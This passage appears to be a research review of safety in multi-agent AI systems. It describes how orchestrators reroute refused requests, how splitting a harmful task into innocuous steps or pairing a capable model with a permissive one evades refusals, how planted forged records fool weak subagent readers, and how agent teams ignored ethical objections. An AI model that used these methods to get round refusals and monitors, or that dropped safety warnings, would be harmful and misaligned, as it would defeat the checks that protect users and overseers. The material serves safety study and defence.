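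Arora and colleagues describe two runs that produced the same harmful result in different ways. In the LangGraph run, the orchestrator didn't identify the request as harmful and gave all of it to a worker, which refused. The orchestrator then rerouted the request to another worker, which completed it. Both workers ran on GPT-4o. A different role and prompt were apparently enough to turn a refusal into compliance, so a model doesn't have one fixed set of requests that it refuses.

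In the Magentic-One run, the orchestrator detected the malicious intent and put a warning in its plan. The warning had no effect because the worker received only the context for its own step, and carried that step out.

Arora and colleagues call overridden worker refusals infrequent, and count them in no more than 4.7% of runs. That is partly because workers seldom refused at all. With Magentic-One on RedCode, where the 4.7% occurred, a worker objected in only 13.7% of runs, and about a third of those objections failed to stop the task. The count also includes objections that came after another agent had already finished the harmful step, which were too late rather than overridden. A builder could prevent overrides with a rule that a refusal ends the task, but would need an earlier check to deal with late refusals.

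According to the paper, another cause is atomic instructions, meaning single actions such as opening a page or clicking a button. One SafeArena task was to create a forum devoted to attacking an actor. LangGraph gave its web-browsing worker the entire task, and the worker refused. Magentic-One gave its worker one click at a time, and the worker built the forum because no single click looked harmful.

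The totals are weaker evidence for this explanation than the example is. No agent refused in 66% of Magentic-One's SafeArena runs, compared with 30% of LangGraph's. Most of that gap arose before any worker received an instruction, because LangGraph's planner stopped 52% of tasks and Magentic-One's stopped only 3%. Among the tasks that got past the planner, workers stopped about a third in both systems. LangGraph's planner had probably already stopped the most obviously harmful tasks, leaving its workers with ones that were harder to recognize, so atomic instructions may still matter. Testing that would require changing the size of the instructions while keeping the rest of the framework the same.

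A second experiment replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, in the three centralised systems. On AgentHarm, LangGraph stopped 80% of tasks with Qwen and 83% with GPT-4o, but the Qwen system relied more on its workers to refuse. The GPT-4o planner stopped 79% of tasks, while the Qwen planner stopped 43% and the workers another 38%. Replacing the workers with ones that never refused would therefore lower the share of tasks stopped by at most five points in the GPT-4o system and by as many as 38 in the Qwen system. On RedCode, the same change would make little difference to the Qwen systems, because no agent refused in 90% of LangGraph runs and 99% of Magentic-One runs.

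### Fallback by design

Some systems reroute refused requests on purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse and can stop the main model from answering. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), if the classifiers linked a request to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, the request would go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and the user would see a notice. The company said that rerouting happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

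The handover was far more common in coding tests. Davidovich and colleagues ran Fable 5 in 801 trials on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with the fallback switched on. Opus 4.8 served 29.9% of all requests and appeared in 27.6% of trials, whereas Anthropic had reported 20.9% of trials for the same benchmark. In 12.9% of trials, Opus did all the work. An agent listed as running on Fable 5 may therefore be running on two models, in which case its safety score measures the two combined.

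Rerouting didn't help with one task, which involved designing a protein. Opus 4.8 was already handling every request in those trials, and it refused, as did every other Claude model in the study. Under the intersection rule, switching among models can't complete a task they all refuse.

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found no handover from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. They put questions from eight medical and biological benchmarks to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets a developer's software call the model. On six of the benchmarks, Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions, with the highest rate on RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. All 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name, with no sign of Opus 4.8. Opus refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the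 four text benchmarks, so a working fallback would have turned nearly all of those refusals into answers. Okonkwo and colleagues concluded that the refusals didn't fit the mechanism Anthropic had described.

One API parameter probably explains why, with the same two models, a block was final in Okonkwo and colleagues' study but led to a second attempt in Davidovich and colleagues'. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that switching is automatic in the company's apps and in Claude Code, but that API customers have to turn it on. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's developer documentation from launch, also had developers request switching. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API and do not mention requesting it, while Davidovich and colleagues did request it.

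Builders have considerable control over this boundary, according to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*. They can accept the fallback that Anthropic recommends for each category of blocked request, or name up to three models from a permitted list. The API tries them in order and returns a refusal if they all decline. By default, refusals stand in categories with no recommended fallback, such as attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. The API passes a request on only when a classifier blocks it, not when Fable 5 itself declines in an ordinary reply.

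The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool, so it must be configured separately for each subagent. An orchestrator's blocked requests may therefore go to another model while its workers' blocked requests fail, or the other way round. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so whether the system refuses a request can depend on traffic.

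The classifiers also check what the model reads, including files and search results. A planted document that looks like malware research could therefore change which model reads the rest of the supplier contracts, even though the manager asked for nothing suspicious. If the fallback were off, the same document could stop the task.

### Why a handover need not lower safety

A deliberately over-cautious filter refuses some harmless requests, and complying with the requests it refuses is not equally bad in every case. The count of the 100 requests leaves out these differences, so for such a filter it overstates the risk of a fallback, which sends whatever the strict component refuses to a more permissive one.

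Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The filter covered harmful requests, requests with both good and bad uses, and a safety margin of requests that were very probably harmless. Passing a student's question about enzymes to another model doesn't make the system less safe. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, a change that would have been reckless if most of the blocked questions had been dangerous.

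Some requests the filter catches really are harmful, and the argument for handing those over is that the model receiving them is less capable. Biology requests now go to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology than Fable 5 and so less useful to someone planning an attack. Opus 5 also has its own safeguards. A malicious user could have asked Opus 5 directly, so the handover gives them little they couldn't already get.

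Suppose the filter blocks 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the fallback model refuses 15 of those 20. Whether the handover lowers safety depends on what would happen without it. If the requests would otherwise get a hard block, the handover lets five harmful ones through. If users would otherwise open the fallback model themselves, it lets through none that wouldn't have got through anyway. If Fable 5 would otherwise run unfiltered, the handover replaces the stronger model's help with the weaker model's. The last two alternatives seem more realistic for a public service that already offers both models. A hard block is the relevant comparison for a company whose product gives users no other access to the fallback model.

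The capability argument is Anthropic's own, and its post gives no figure for how many harmful requests Opus 5 goes on to answer. The argument is probably weaker for cybersecurity. Anthropic's launch announcement cites an outside tester who found Fable 5's safeguards against harmful cyber requests more robust than those of Opus 4.8, which receives such requests when Fable 5's filter blocks them. The system therefore passes these requests to a model with weaker safeguards and relies on that model being less able to do damage. The capability gap between the models also has to last. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 now also fall back to Opus 4.8, so the older model has to remain available as the less capable alternative.

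Bhatti and Vaddina give a reason to test the particular pair of models. They used logged runs to estimate what would happen if a system switched models whenever the first one detected a malicious instruction in a tool's output. An attacker could lower GPT-5.4's detection rate by 19.6 percentage points by choosing the instruction's wording, and so prevent some of the switches. This raised or lowered the estimated harm depending on the fallback model, because preventing a switch helps the attacker if the fallback is safer against that attack and can otherwise protect the user. The estimate assumes that the first model signals a detection before it acts, which may not happen in a live agent.

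## Systems less safe than any of their models

The weakest-link claim can overestimate a system's safety. Some combinations of models complete more than ten times as many harmful tasks as the least safe of them does alone. This can happen when an orchestrator splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless, so that each worker does part of a task it would have refused as a whole. It can also happen when one model has the skill for a harmful task but would refuse it, and another would comply but lacks the skill.

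### Harmless parts of a harmful task

Suppose one worker in the contracts assistant can open confidential contracts but has no connection to the outside world, and another can email outsiders but can't open contracts. Each would pass a test for leaks because neither could leak a contract alone, but together they could. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. Its counterexample is deliberately small, with only three capabilities, so it proves that such systems exist but doesn't show how common they are.

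A further problem is that a language model can judge only the text it is given. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested three guard models, which classify text as harmful or benign, on the parts of 253 harmful tasks, showing them each part without the rest of its task. The models labelled about 97% of the parts benign. The benchmark's designers had built the parts to look harmless, so an orchestrator that splits a task only to get it done may leave more of the harmful purpose visible.

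One remedy is to let the guard see related requests together. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a small model that finds requests with the same underlying aim, even when they arrive in different conversations. The paper also found that larger models could be more harmful than smaller ones from the same family when someone recombined answers that were each permitted on their own.

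Models differ considerably in how safely they handle split requests. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* tested five models on harmful queries spread over several files. Either one agent or a set of sub-agents read the files. Qwen3.6-Plus stayed robust throughout, while DeepSeek V3.2 did badly in one of the multi-agent conditions. Gemma 4 31B became less safe when it read the pieces itself, but its harm scores were close to zero when sub-agents read them. The low scores could mean that the system refused or that it failed to reassemble the query.

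### Skill from one model, willingness from another

The idea that two models can each supply what the other lacks goes back to Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024). *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* considers a person with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that accepts them but does them badly. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult part that is harmless on its own with an easier part that is harmful. The person can give the capable model only the harmless part, which it has no reason to refuse, and leave the harmful part to the weaker model. Even a perfectly aligned model could therefore contribute to harm.

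The experiments covered four kinds of task: code with a deliberate security flaw, explicit images, hacking scripts, and tweets meant to turn particular users against a politician. The capable models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3, and the weaker ones were open models. For comparison, each language model also attempted the tasks alone, first in one go and then in parts.

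| Task and models | Weaker model, whole task | Weaker model, in parts | Capable model alone (better score) | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code: Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code: Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code: Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 16.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
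| Explicit images in unrealistic settings: Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 30.0% |

Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded 42.7% of the time, far above the sum of their separate rates. A system that fails whenever any one of its models fails can't fail more often than that sum. This limit doesn't apply here because the models did different work together than they did when tested alone.

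Splitting the task achieved very little without the second model and often made the weaker model do worse. The gain from combining models also varied. On flawed code, Mixtral improved by six points with Opus but did slightly worse with the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. On the tweets, the combination's improvement grew from 5% to 33% when the same tweets had to influence two users instead of one, which suggests that a capable partner matters more when the task is harder.

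The models are old, GPT-4 judged the code and scripts, and the Twitter users were simulated. Jones and colleagues also assumed that a person deliberately chose which model got which part. An ordinary orchestrator isn't designed to get round refusals, but a system that reroutes refused work divides tasks in nearly the same way, because the strict model keeps the parts it accepts and the permissive one gets the rest. Binding refusals don't protect the system when the strict model is given nothing it would refuse.

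*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines the strong model's contribution as the success rate with its help minus the weak model's success rate alone. By this measure, a strong model adds much only on tasks that are too hard for the weak one. So as freely available models improve, misuse may succeed more often while depending less on any guarded model. The weak model can also keep some of the benefit after the two are no longer used together. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning an open model on a guarded model's harmless outputs could give it about 40% of the guarded model's advantage in a hazardous field.

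### One model in thirteen layouts

Jones and colleagues' combinations included a more permissive model. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, used the same model in every role, so that none was more permissive than the others, and changed only the layout of the system.

The study compared 13 layouts. One was a single agent. In three, an orchestrator directed one worker, giving it a broad goal, a detailed plan or one action at a time. In three more, the orchestrator directed two, three or four specialists, each limited to certain kinds of action, such as clicking or filling in forms. Two had no orchestrator. In one of these, the chain, four specialists worked in a fixed order, and in the other, the mesh, they passed work freely among themselves. The last four let agents see their own earlier reasoning or the whole shared history.

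The user openly asked for something harmful in each of 100 browser tasks, 160 coding tasks and 44 desktop tasks. Hagag and colleagues recorded whether the system refused while planning, refused during execution, took some harmful steps without finishing, or completed the task. The table shows the main results with GPT-4o in every role.

| Layout (GPT-4o throughout) | Browser: refused at planning | Browser: completed | Coding: refused at planning | Coding: refused at execution | Coding: completed | Desktop: completed |
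|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 10% | 84.4% | 2.5% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| One worker, broad goal | 94% | 5% | 53.1% | 11.9% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| One worker, detailed plan | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 13.8% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| One worker, one action at a time | 82% | 3% | 37.5% | 16.9% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Two specialists | 40% | 38% | 14.4% | 35.6% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Three specialists | 43% | 27% | 13.8% | 38.8% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
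| Four specialists | 45% | 31% | 25.6% | 31.9% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four | 53% | 16% | 8.1% | 26.2% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four | 78% | 7% | 33.1% | 26.9% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

With two specialists, GPT-4o completed nearly four times as many harmful browser tasks as it did alone. With one worker it completed fewer, although a difference of five to seven tasks in a hundred could be chance. In coding, every multi-agent layout did worse than the single agent, and the chain did worst. The chain also seemed to do worse than the single agent on desktop tasks, but that comparison rests on seven completed tasks against two.

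Browser systems with specialists completed 95% to 98% of harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent, so a builder who looked only at these completion rates would have picked a dangerous layout.

Hagag and colleagues blame the splitting of the task, since each specialist receives a narrow instruction that hides the overall aim, much like the atomic instructions that Arora and colleagues described. This fits the finding that, with two browser specialists, only 2% of tasks ended with a specialist refusing. But it can't explain why refusals at planning fell from 75% to 40%, because the orchestrator still received the whole request. The same model refused 94% of the same requests at planning when it had to set a broad goal for one worker. Something about planning for specialists, perhaps the instructions that came with the role, seems to have made GPT-4o less likely to refuse before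 it had split the task.

In coding, the workers refused far more often and caught some of what the planning stage had let through, but completed harm remained above the single agent's level.

Giving agents more information didn't reliably help either. Full shared memory cut the rate of completed harm from 20.6% to 15.0% in the coding mesh, but raised it from 17.5% to 23.8% in the coding system with an orchestrator and four specialists. It hardly changed the browser results.

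Five other models did the browser tasks in the same layouts.

| Model in every role | Completed alone | Lowest in any multi-agent layout | Highest in any multi-agent layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 11% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 3% | 38% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 26% | 45% |

A model's own safety still matters a lot. GPT-5.4 in its worst layout was at least as safe as GPT-4o in its best. The single-agent scores also predicted fairly well which models would stay safe in a multi-agent system, but not how much less safe the others would become.

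The desktop tasks were an exception. Working alone, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of the harmful ones, and in two of the layouts with one worker it completed 15.9%, both higher than GPT-4o's figures. The two models refused at similar rates when working alone, but GPT-4o could do almost none of the harmless desktop tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 42% of them. GPT-4o's better safety score was therefore probably due partly to a lack of skill. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful ones with an orchestrator and 1.2% of them in the chain.

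### Diffusion of responsibility

A team of agents can also do harm that nobody asked for. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared single agents with groups running on the same model on 12 business tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups met the business goals better but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. Refusals by the single agents accounted for only about 22% of the gap on the consulting tasks. In the consulting groups, agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to them.

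With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the gap between scores alone and in a group nearly closed in two of three settings but was as large as before in the third. Shen and colleagues found little sign of a gap with GPT-4.1, which scored poorly even alone, or with GPT-5-mini, which struggled to follow the procedures for working in a group.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. They tested five Claude models, using only one model in each team. In the software tasks, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message one another. For comparison, a single coding agent did the same job. Most combinations of model and set-up had about 30 runs.

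One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both on the test set of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, because treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the other software task, a news recommender had to attract views while avoiding misinformation, and the most popular articles were mostly false.

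The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Model in every role | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
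| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap between teams and a single agent on one task and the smallest on the other. In ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 teams again did clearly worse than a single agent, and Opus 4.7 teams did somewhat worse. The other models had smaller gaps.

A fair objection is that the team weighed its two assigned goals differently, accepting a lower safety score for a better business score. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard because it could see the whole problem. Their transcripts suggest that the teams often made no deliberate choice, because no agent had run the finished program and checked which people it missed.

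They call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that people may fail to act when others could act instead. A coder assigned one module has little reason to test the assembled program. If it notices missed patients, it may treat them as another agent's problem. This failure is hard to train away in a single agent because keeping to an assignment is usually good behaviour.

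To measure diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to record from the logs whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team, averaged over the models. Controlling for those three behaviours in a regression reduced the gap to 3.9 points. On the news task, the gap shrank only from 12.4 to 10.4 points, so diffusion of responsibility explains much less there. The sepsis result is only suggestive, because nobody assigned these behaviours at random and the model labelling the logs had access to each run's outcome.

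The experiments on remedies are firmer evidence because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the remedies at random. Mutual review didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A safety lead, one coder responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file, helped much more on the sepsis task. The researchers also had the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. The table gives each arrangement's gain over the ordinary team, in points.

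| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The specification seems to have made each coder on the sepsis teams more cautious, though it didn't make the teams test more. The lead made sure that someone checked the result, which would explain why the specification and the lead worked best together. With both, the Opus 4.6 team still scored eight points below a single agent on the news task. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead was enough to raise a team's score above the single agent's.

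### Why mixed systems need a same-model control

Neither the equality reading nor the averaging claim can explain GPT-4o's rise from 10% to 38%, because GPT-4o filled every role and the system had no weaker model. If two of those roles had run on a cheaper model, most observers would have blamed that model for the rise.

The way to avoid this mistake is to run the same layout with one model throughout. Let f_A be model A's failure rate alone, F_AA the rate of a system with A in every role, and F_AB the rate after model B takes over one of the roles. The total change then has two parts:

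F_AB − f_A = (F_AA − f_A) + (F_AB − F_AA)

The first bracket is the effect of the layout and the second is the effect of the other model within that layout.

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 desktop tasks in which the user's instruction is innocent but carrying it out can cause harm, for instance by entering a password on a fake website. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone and on 92.7% when it was the worker in a multi-agent system with GPT-5 as the orchestrator. Most of this increase doesn't seem to be due to GPT-5, because the rate calculated from their results is still 90.7% when Sonnet fills both roles. Jones and colleagues' experiment with flawed code points to the opposite conclusion.

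| | A alone | A in every role | A and B together | Effect of the layout | Effect of the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues: A is Claude 4.5 Sonnet, B is GPT-5 | 73.0% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 17.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Jones and colleagues: A is Llama 2 70B, B is Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 1.3 points | 39.4 points |

Without the middle figure, both cases would look like harm from mixing models. Ding and colleagues' layout effect also includes the effect of extra steps in which to do damage, since the multi-agent system could take up to 25 steps and Sonnet alone only 15.

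A full comparison also needs a system with B in every role. Jones and colleagues ran that version, and it scored zero, so their combination was worse than either model filling every role by itself. Ding and colleagues' comparison has no system with GPT-5 in both roles, so it doesn't show whether the mixed system was worse than both same-model versions or somewhere between them. Wang and Mannby include a same-tier control in their forged-record study for much the same reason. The control also needs the same layout as the mixed system, because GPT-4o's baseline on the browser tasks would be 5% with one worker and a detailed plan, and 38% with two specialists.

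## A weak model reading for a strong one: the most direct test

Wang and Mannby came closest to testing the weakest-link claim directly. They had a strong model answer questions while a weaker one read files for it. For some attacks, they also tested the strong model alone, the weak model alone, and the strong model in both roles, which are nearly all the comparisons needed to assess a mixed system. They conclude that a system "is only as safe as its weakest link". Their results show that a weak reader can undo a strong model's caution, but don't fully support that broader conclusion.

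### 180 questions and a forged record

Each of the 180 questions asked about an invented fact, such as who designed a certain treaty, and offered two names to choose from. Wang and Mannby made up the facts so that no model could answer from memory. They planted one or more forgeries supporting the wrong name in a folder that always contained the genuine record and other genuine files.

Most of the forgeries had the same two flaws. Their dates were earlier than that of the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked the accession line, an archive's registration entry, that every genuine record carried. Wang and Mannby used six kinds of attack:

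- Correction: a notice amending the genuine record.
- Flawless correction: the same notice without the two flaws.
- Annotation: a senior archivist's signed note about a supposed misreading of the record.
- Repetition: several further sources with the same false reading.
- Combined attack: the correction, annotation and repetition together, as five documents in a store of 35 files.
- Injected instruction: a direct order to the reading model, with no pretence of being a record.

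In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 the reader. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol was the orchestrator and GPT-5.6-terra the reader. Wang and Mannby also wrote a small reference program to try more pairs of models. The injected instruction failed wherever they tried it. For the other attacks, the table shows how many questions, out of 180 unless noted, each arrangement answered with the attacker's answer. A dash marks a comparison they didn't run.

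| Program | Attack | Orchestrator alone | Weak reader alone | Orchestrator with weak reader | Same model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | Flawless correction | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Claude Code | Annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Combined attack | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex | Correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Flawless correction | 180 | – | 180 | – |
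| Codex | Annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | Combined attack | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | Repetition | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Reference program | Combined attack | 27 | – | 149 | – |
| Reference program | Repetition | 0 of 540 | – | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

Under the combined attack in Claude Code, Opus 5 gave the attacker's answer once when it read the files itself and 75 times when Haiku read for it. When a second Opus 5 did the reading, the system never gave that answer. This is the most convincing result in the study, because only the reader differed from the Haiku setup. Wang and Mannby also had the weak readers search a store with no forgeries in it, and neither product made any harmful revisions. So the 75 errors don't come from delegation itself or from Haiku's ordinary mistakes.

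The last row of the table pools eight pairs of models.

| Orchestrator | Reader | Attacker's answer, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 118 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-4o-mini | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-4o-mini | 97 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5-nano | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

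Replacing Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator changed the total by one question when gpt-4o-mini was the reader. Changing the reader while keeping Opus 4.6 as the orchestrator moved the total from 4 to 148. This is good evidence that the reader mattered far more than the orchestrator in this task.

Wang and Mannby also state that harm rises steadily as the reader gets weaker, but the table doesn't really support this. They label the readers only "weak" or "same", and the most harmful one, gpt-oss-20b, is a 2025 reasoning model that scores higher than the much older GPT-3.5-turbo on most ability tests.

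### How close the system came to its weak reader

Wang and Mannby measured how unsafe the weak reader is in only three of the eleven rows, so only those rows can show whether the system is as unsafe as its weak reader. On a scale where the orchestrator's own score is 0 and the weak reader's is 100, the system scores 90 for the annotation in Claude Code, 76 for the annotation in Codex and 55 for the combined attack in Claude Code.

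Only the 90 puts the system close to the weak reader, and it is also the least certain figure, because the two models differed by just 21 questions. Sampling error alone could have put the system anywhere from about 57 to well past 100. The combined attack gives a much better measurement, because the models differed by 135 questions, and it puts the system about midway between them.

As the second section noted, a result like this rules out the floor reading and fits both loose averaging and partial compensation. Compensation, in which Opus 5 rejected some of what Haiku reported, seems more likely, because Haiku did the reading on every question and nothing in the system took an average. We can't confirm this without knowing how many of Haiku's reports supported the false name, and the paper doesn't give that number.

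The results on individual questions fit the weakest-link claim even less well than the totals do. Under the combined attack, the system failed on 42% of the questions that had fooled its reader, Haiku, when it worked alone, and on 41% of those Haiku had answered correctly. The system's failures therefore overlapped with Haiku's little more than they would by chance.

The weak reader's own score is also an imperfect baseline, because inside the system Haiku worked from a brief that Opus wrote. Wang and Mannby planned a matched-brief control that would give the reader the original two-name question word for word, but they report no result for it.

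The missing control is a limited problem for the main finding. The improvised brief alone can't explain the 75 errors, because the reader in the same-model arrangement also worked from one and did almost no harm. But the brief could have made Haiku more or less vulnerable than Haiku was alone, in which case 136 is the wrong number to compare the 75 with.

### When delegation does little extra harm

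According to the paper, strong orchestrators reading for themselves made only two harmful revisions in 1,080 trials. That count covers only four rows of the table and omits every row in which the orchestrator often failed when reading for itself. Over all eleven rows, it failed in 686 of 2,340 trials. Excluding trials with the flawless correction, which gave a reader almost nothing to catch, it still failed in 331 of 1,980, or 17%.

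The limits are clearest in Codex, where GPT-5.6-sol accepted the ordinary correction on 172 questions when it read the files itself, even though the notice had both flaws. A weaker reader could add only eight more. Codex made no errors against repetition, with or without the weak reader. The choice of reader mattered most for forgeries that the strong model usually caught and the weak one usually missed.

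Wang and Mannby acknowledge that they designed the forgeries so that only careful readers would detect them. This was a reasonable way to look for an effect, but we can't use the figures to estimate how often delegation would be harmful in ordinary use. A flawless forgery would fool a strong reader too, so an attacker who could produce one wouldn't need a weak reader.

They also forced the systems to delegate. In Claude Code, they removed the orchestrator's file tools, so it could learn about the files only through Haiku. In Codex, they could only instruct the orchestrator to delegate and then check that it had. Products normally let the orchestrator open a suspicious file itself.

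The Claude Code pairing had once been close to the default. In October 2025, Simon Willison quoted Claude Code's product manager, Catherine Wu, as saying that Haiku 4.5 now powered Explore, the built-in file-search agent. In release notes for the week of 29 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Explore would use the main session's model, capped at Opus, instead of Haiku. Haiku was therefore the standard reader for about eight months, but no longer was when the paper appeared in November 2026.

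Codex was less likely to delegate by default. According to OpenAI's documentation from June 2026, it started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September, it could also start them if a project's standing instructions called for it. These defaults make the experiment less typical of everyday use, though a user who assigns the reading to a cheaper model to save money recreates its setup.

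The result held up in three other kinds of documents. Wang and Mannby repeated the combined attack in an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and an archive of policies, with about 20 questions in each. Orchestrators reading for themselves made no errors in 59 trials, while those with weak readers made 32 in 60. The attack didn't transfer to a code repository, though Wang and Mannby give no figures for that test. They suggest it failed because a single text search is enough to check a claim about code.

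### What the reader's report leaves out

Wang and Mannby offer two explanations for the harm. The first is that the weak reader's report omits the signs of forgery. Claude Code makes these reports visible, so the researchers could compare what Opus 5 noticed in the files with what Haiku passed on. Under the combined attack, Opus pointed out the forged record's missing provenance (evidence of where it came from) in all 180 runs, while Haiku's reports mentioned it in 96.

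The system gave the attacker's answer in 54 of 84 runs (64%) when the report left the warning out, and in 21 of 96 (22%) when the report included it. If every report had included the warning and the rate had stayed at 22%, the system would have given that answer about 39 times instead of 75. So the missing warning might account for roughly half of those 75 errors. This estimate is uncertain, because reports without the warning may have been worse in other ways too.

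The annotation is harder to explain this way. Opus noticed the missing provenance in 179 of 180 runs, while Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 55, an even greater loss. But the system failed in 13% of runs without the warning and 7% of runs with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The second explanation is that an orchestrator checks less when it delegates. Under the combined attack, Opus averaged 6.3 turns of tool use when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby rightly call this explanation a hypothesis. In Claude Code, the drop was partly built into the experiment, because an orchestrator with no file tools can't open a file to check it. They propose a test that forces or forbids one check of the original record while keeping the delegation the same, but they haven't run it.

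How the report arrives may also matter. Wang and Mannby gave models a false report, character-for-character identical each time, either as a subagent's result or as a message from a peer agent. The models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials when it came from a subagent and in 18 of 39 when it came from a peer. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 adopted it only from a subagent. An orchestrator has some reason to trust an agent it sent to read something, and an attacker who fools that agent benefits from the trust.

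### Why handovers lose evidence

When one model summarises a text for another, it tends to leave out details such as the fact that provenance is missing. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts along chains of models. The main story survived, but hedges, quotations and attributions dropped out. People who read the resulting texts found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

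A warning can also be passed on in words too weak to stop the next agent. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied handovers in office tasks where a reviewer had correctly found that an action needed approval first. In one example, the handover mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the next agent went ahead. Across 64 weakened handovers, each given to two models, the next agent chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full statement of the restriction cut this to zero. In a related test, adding back only the instruction to stop was enough, while adding back only the unmet condition left the rate at 73.4%.

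This may explain why Opus 5 failed 21 times even when Haiku's report included the warning. Haiku could have mentioned that a record had no accession line without concluding that the record was unreliable. The comparison is limited because Sun and colleagues deliberately created conditions that would weaken the warnings and told the second agent to proceed despite mere caveats.

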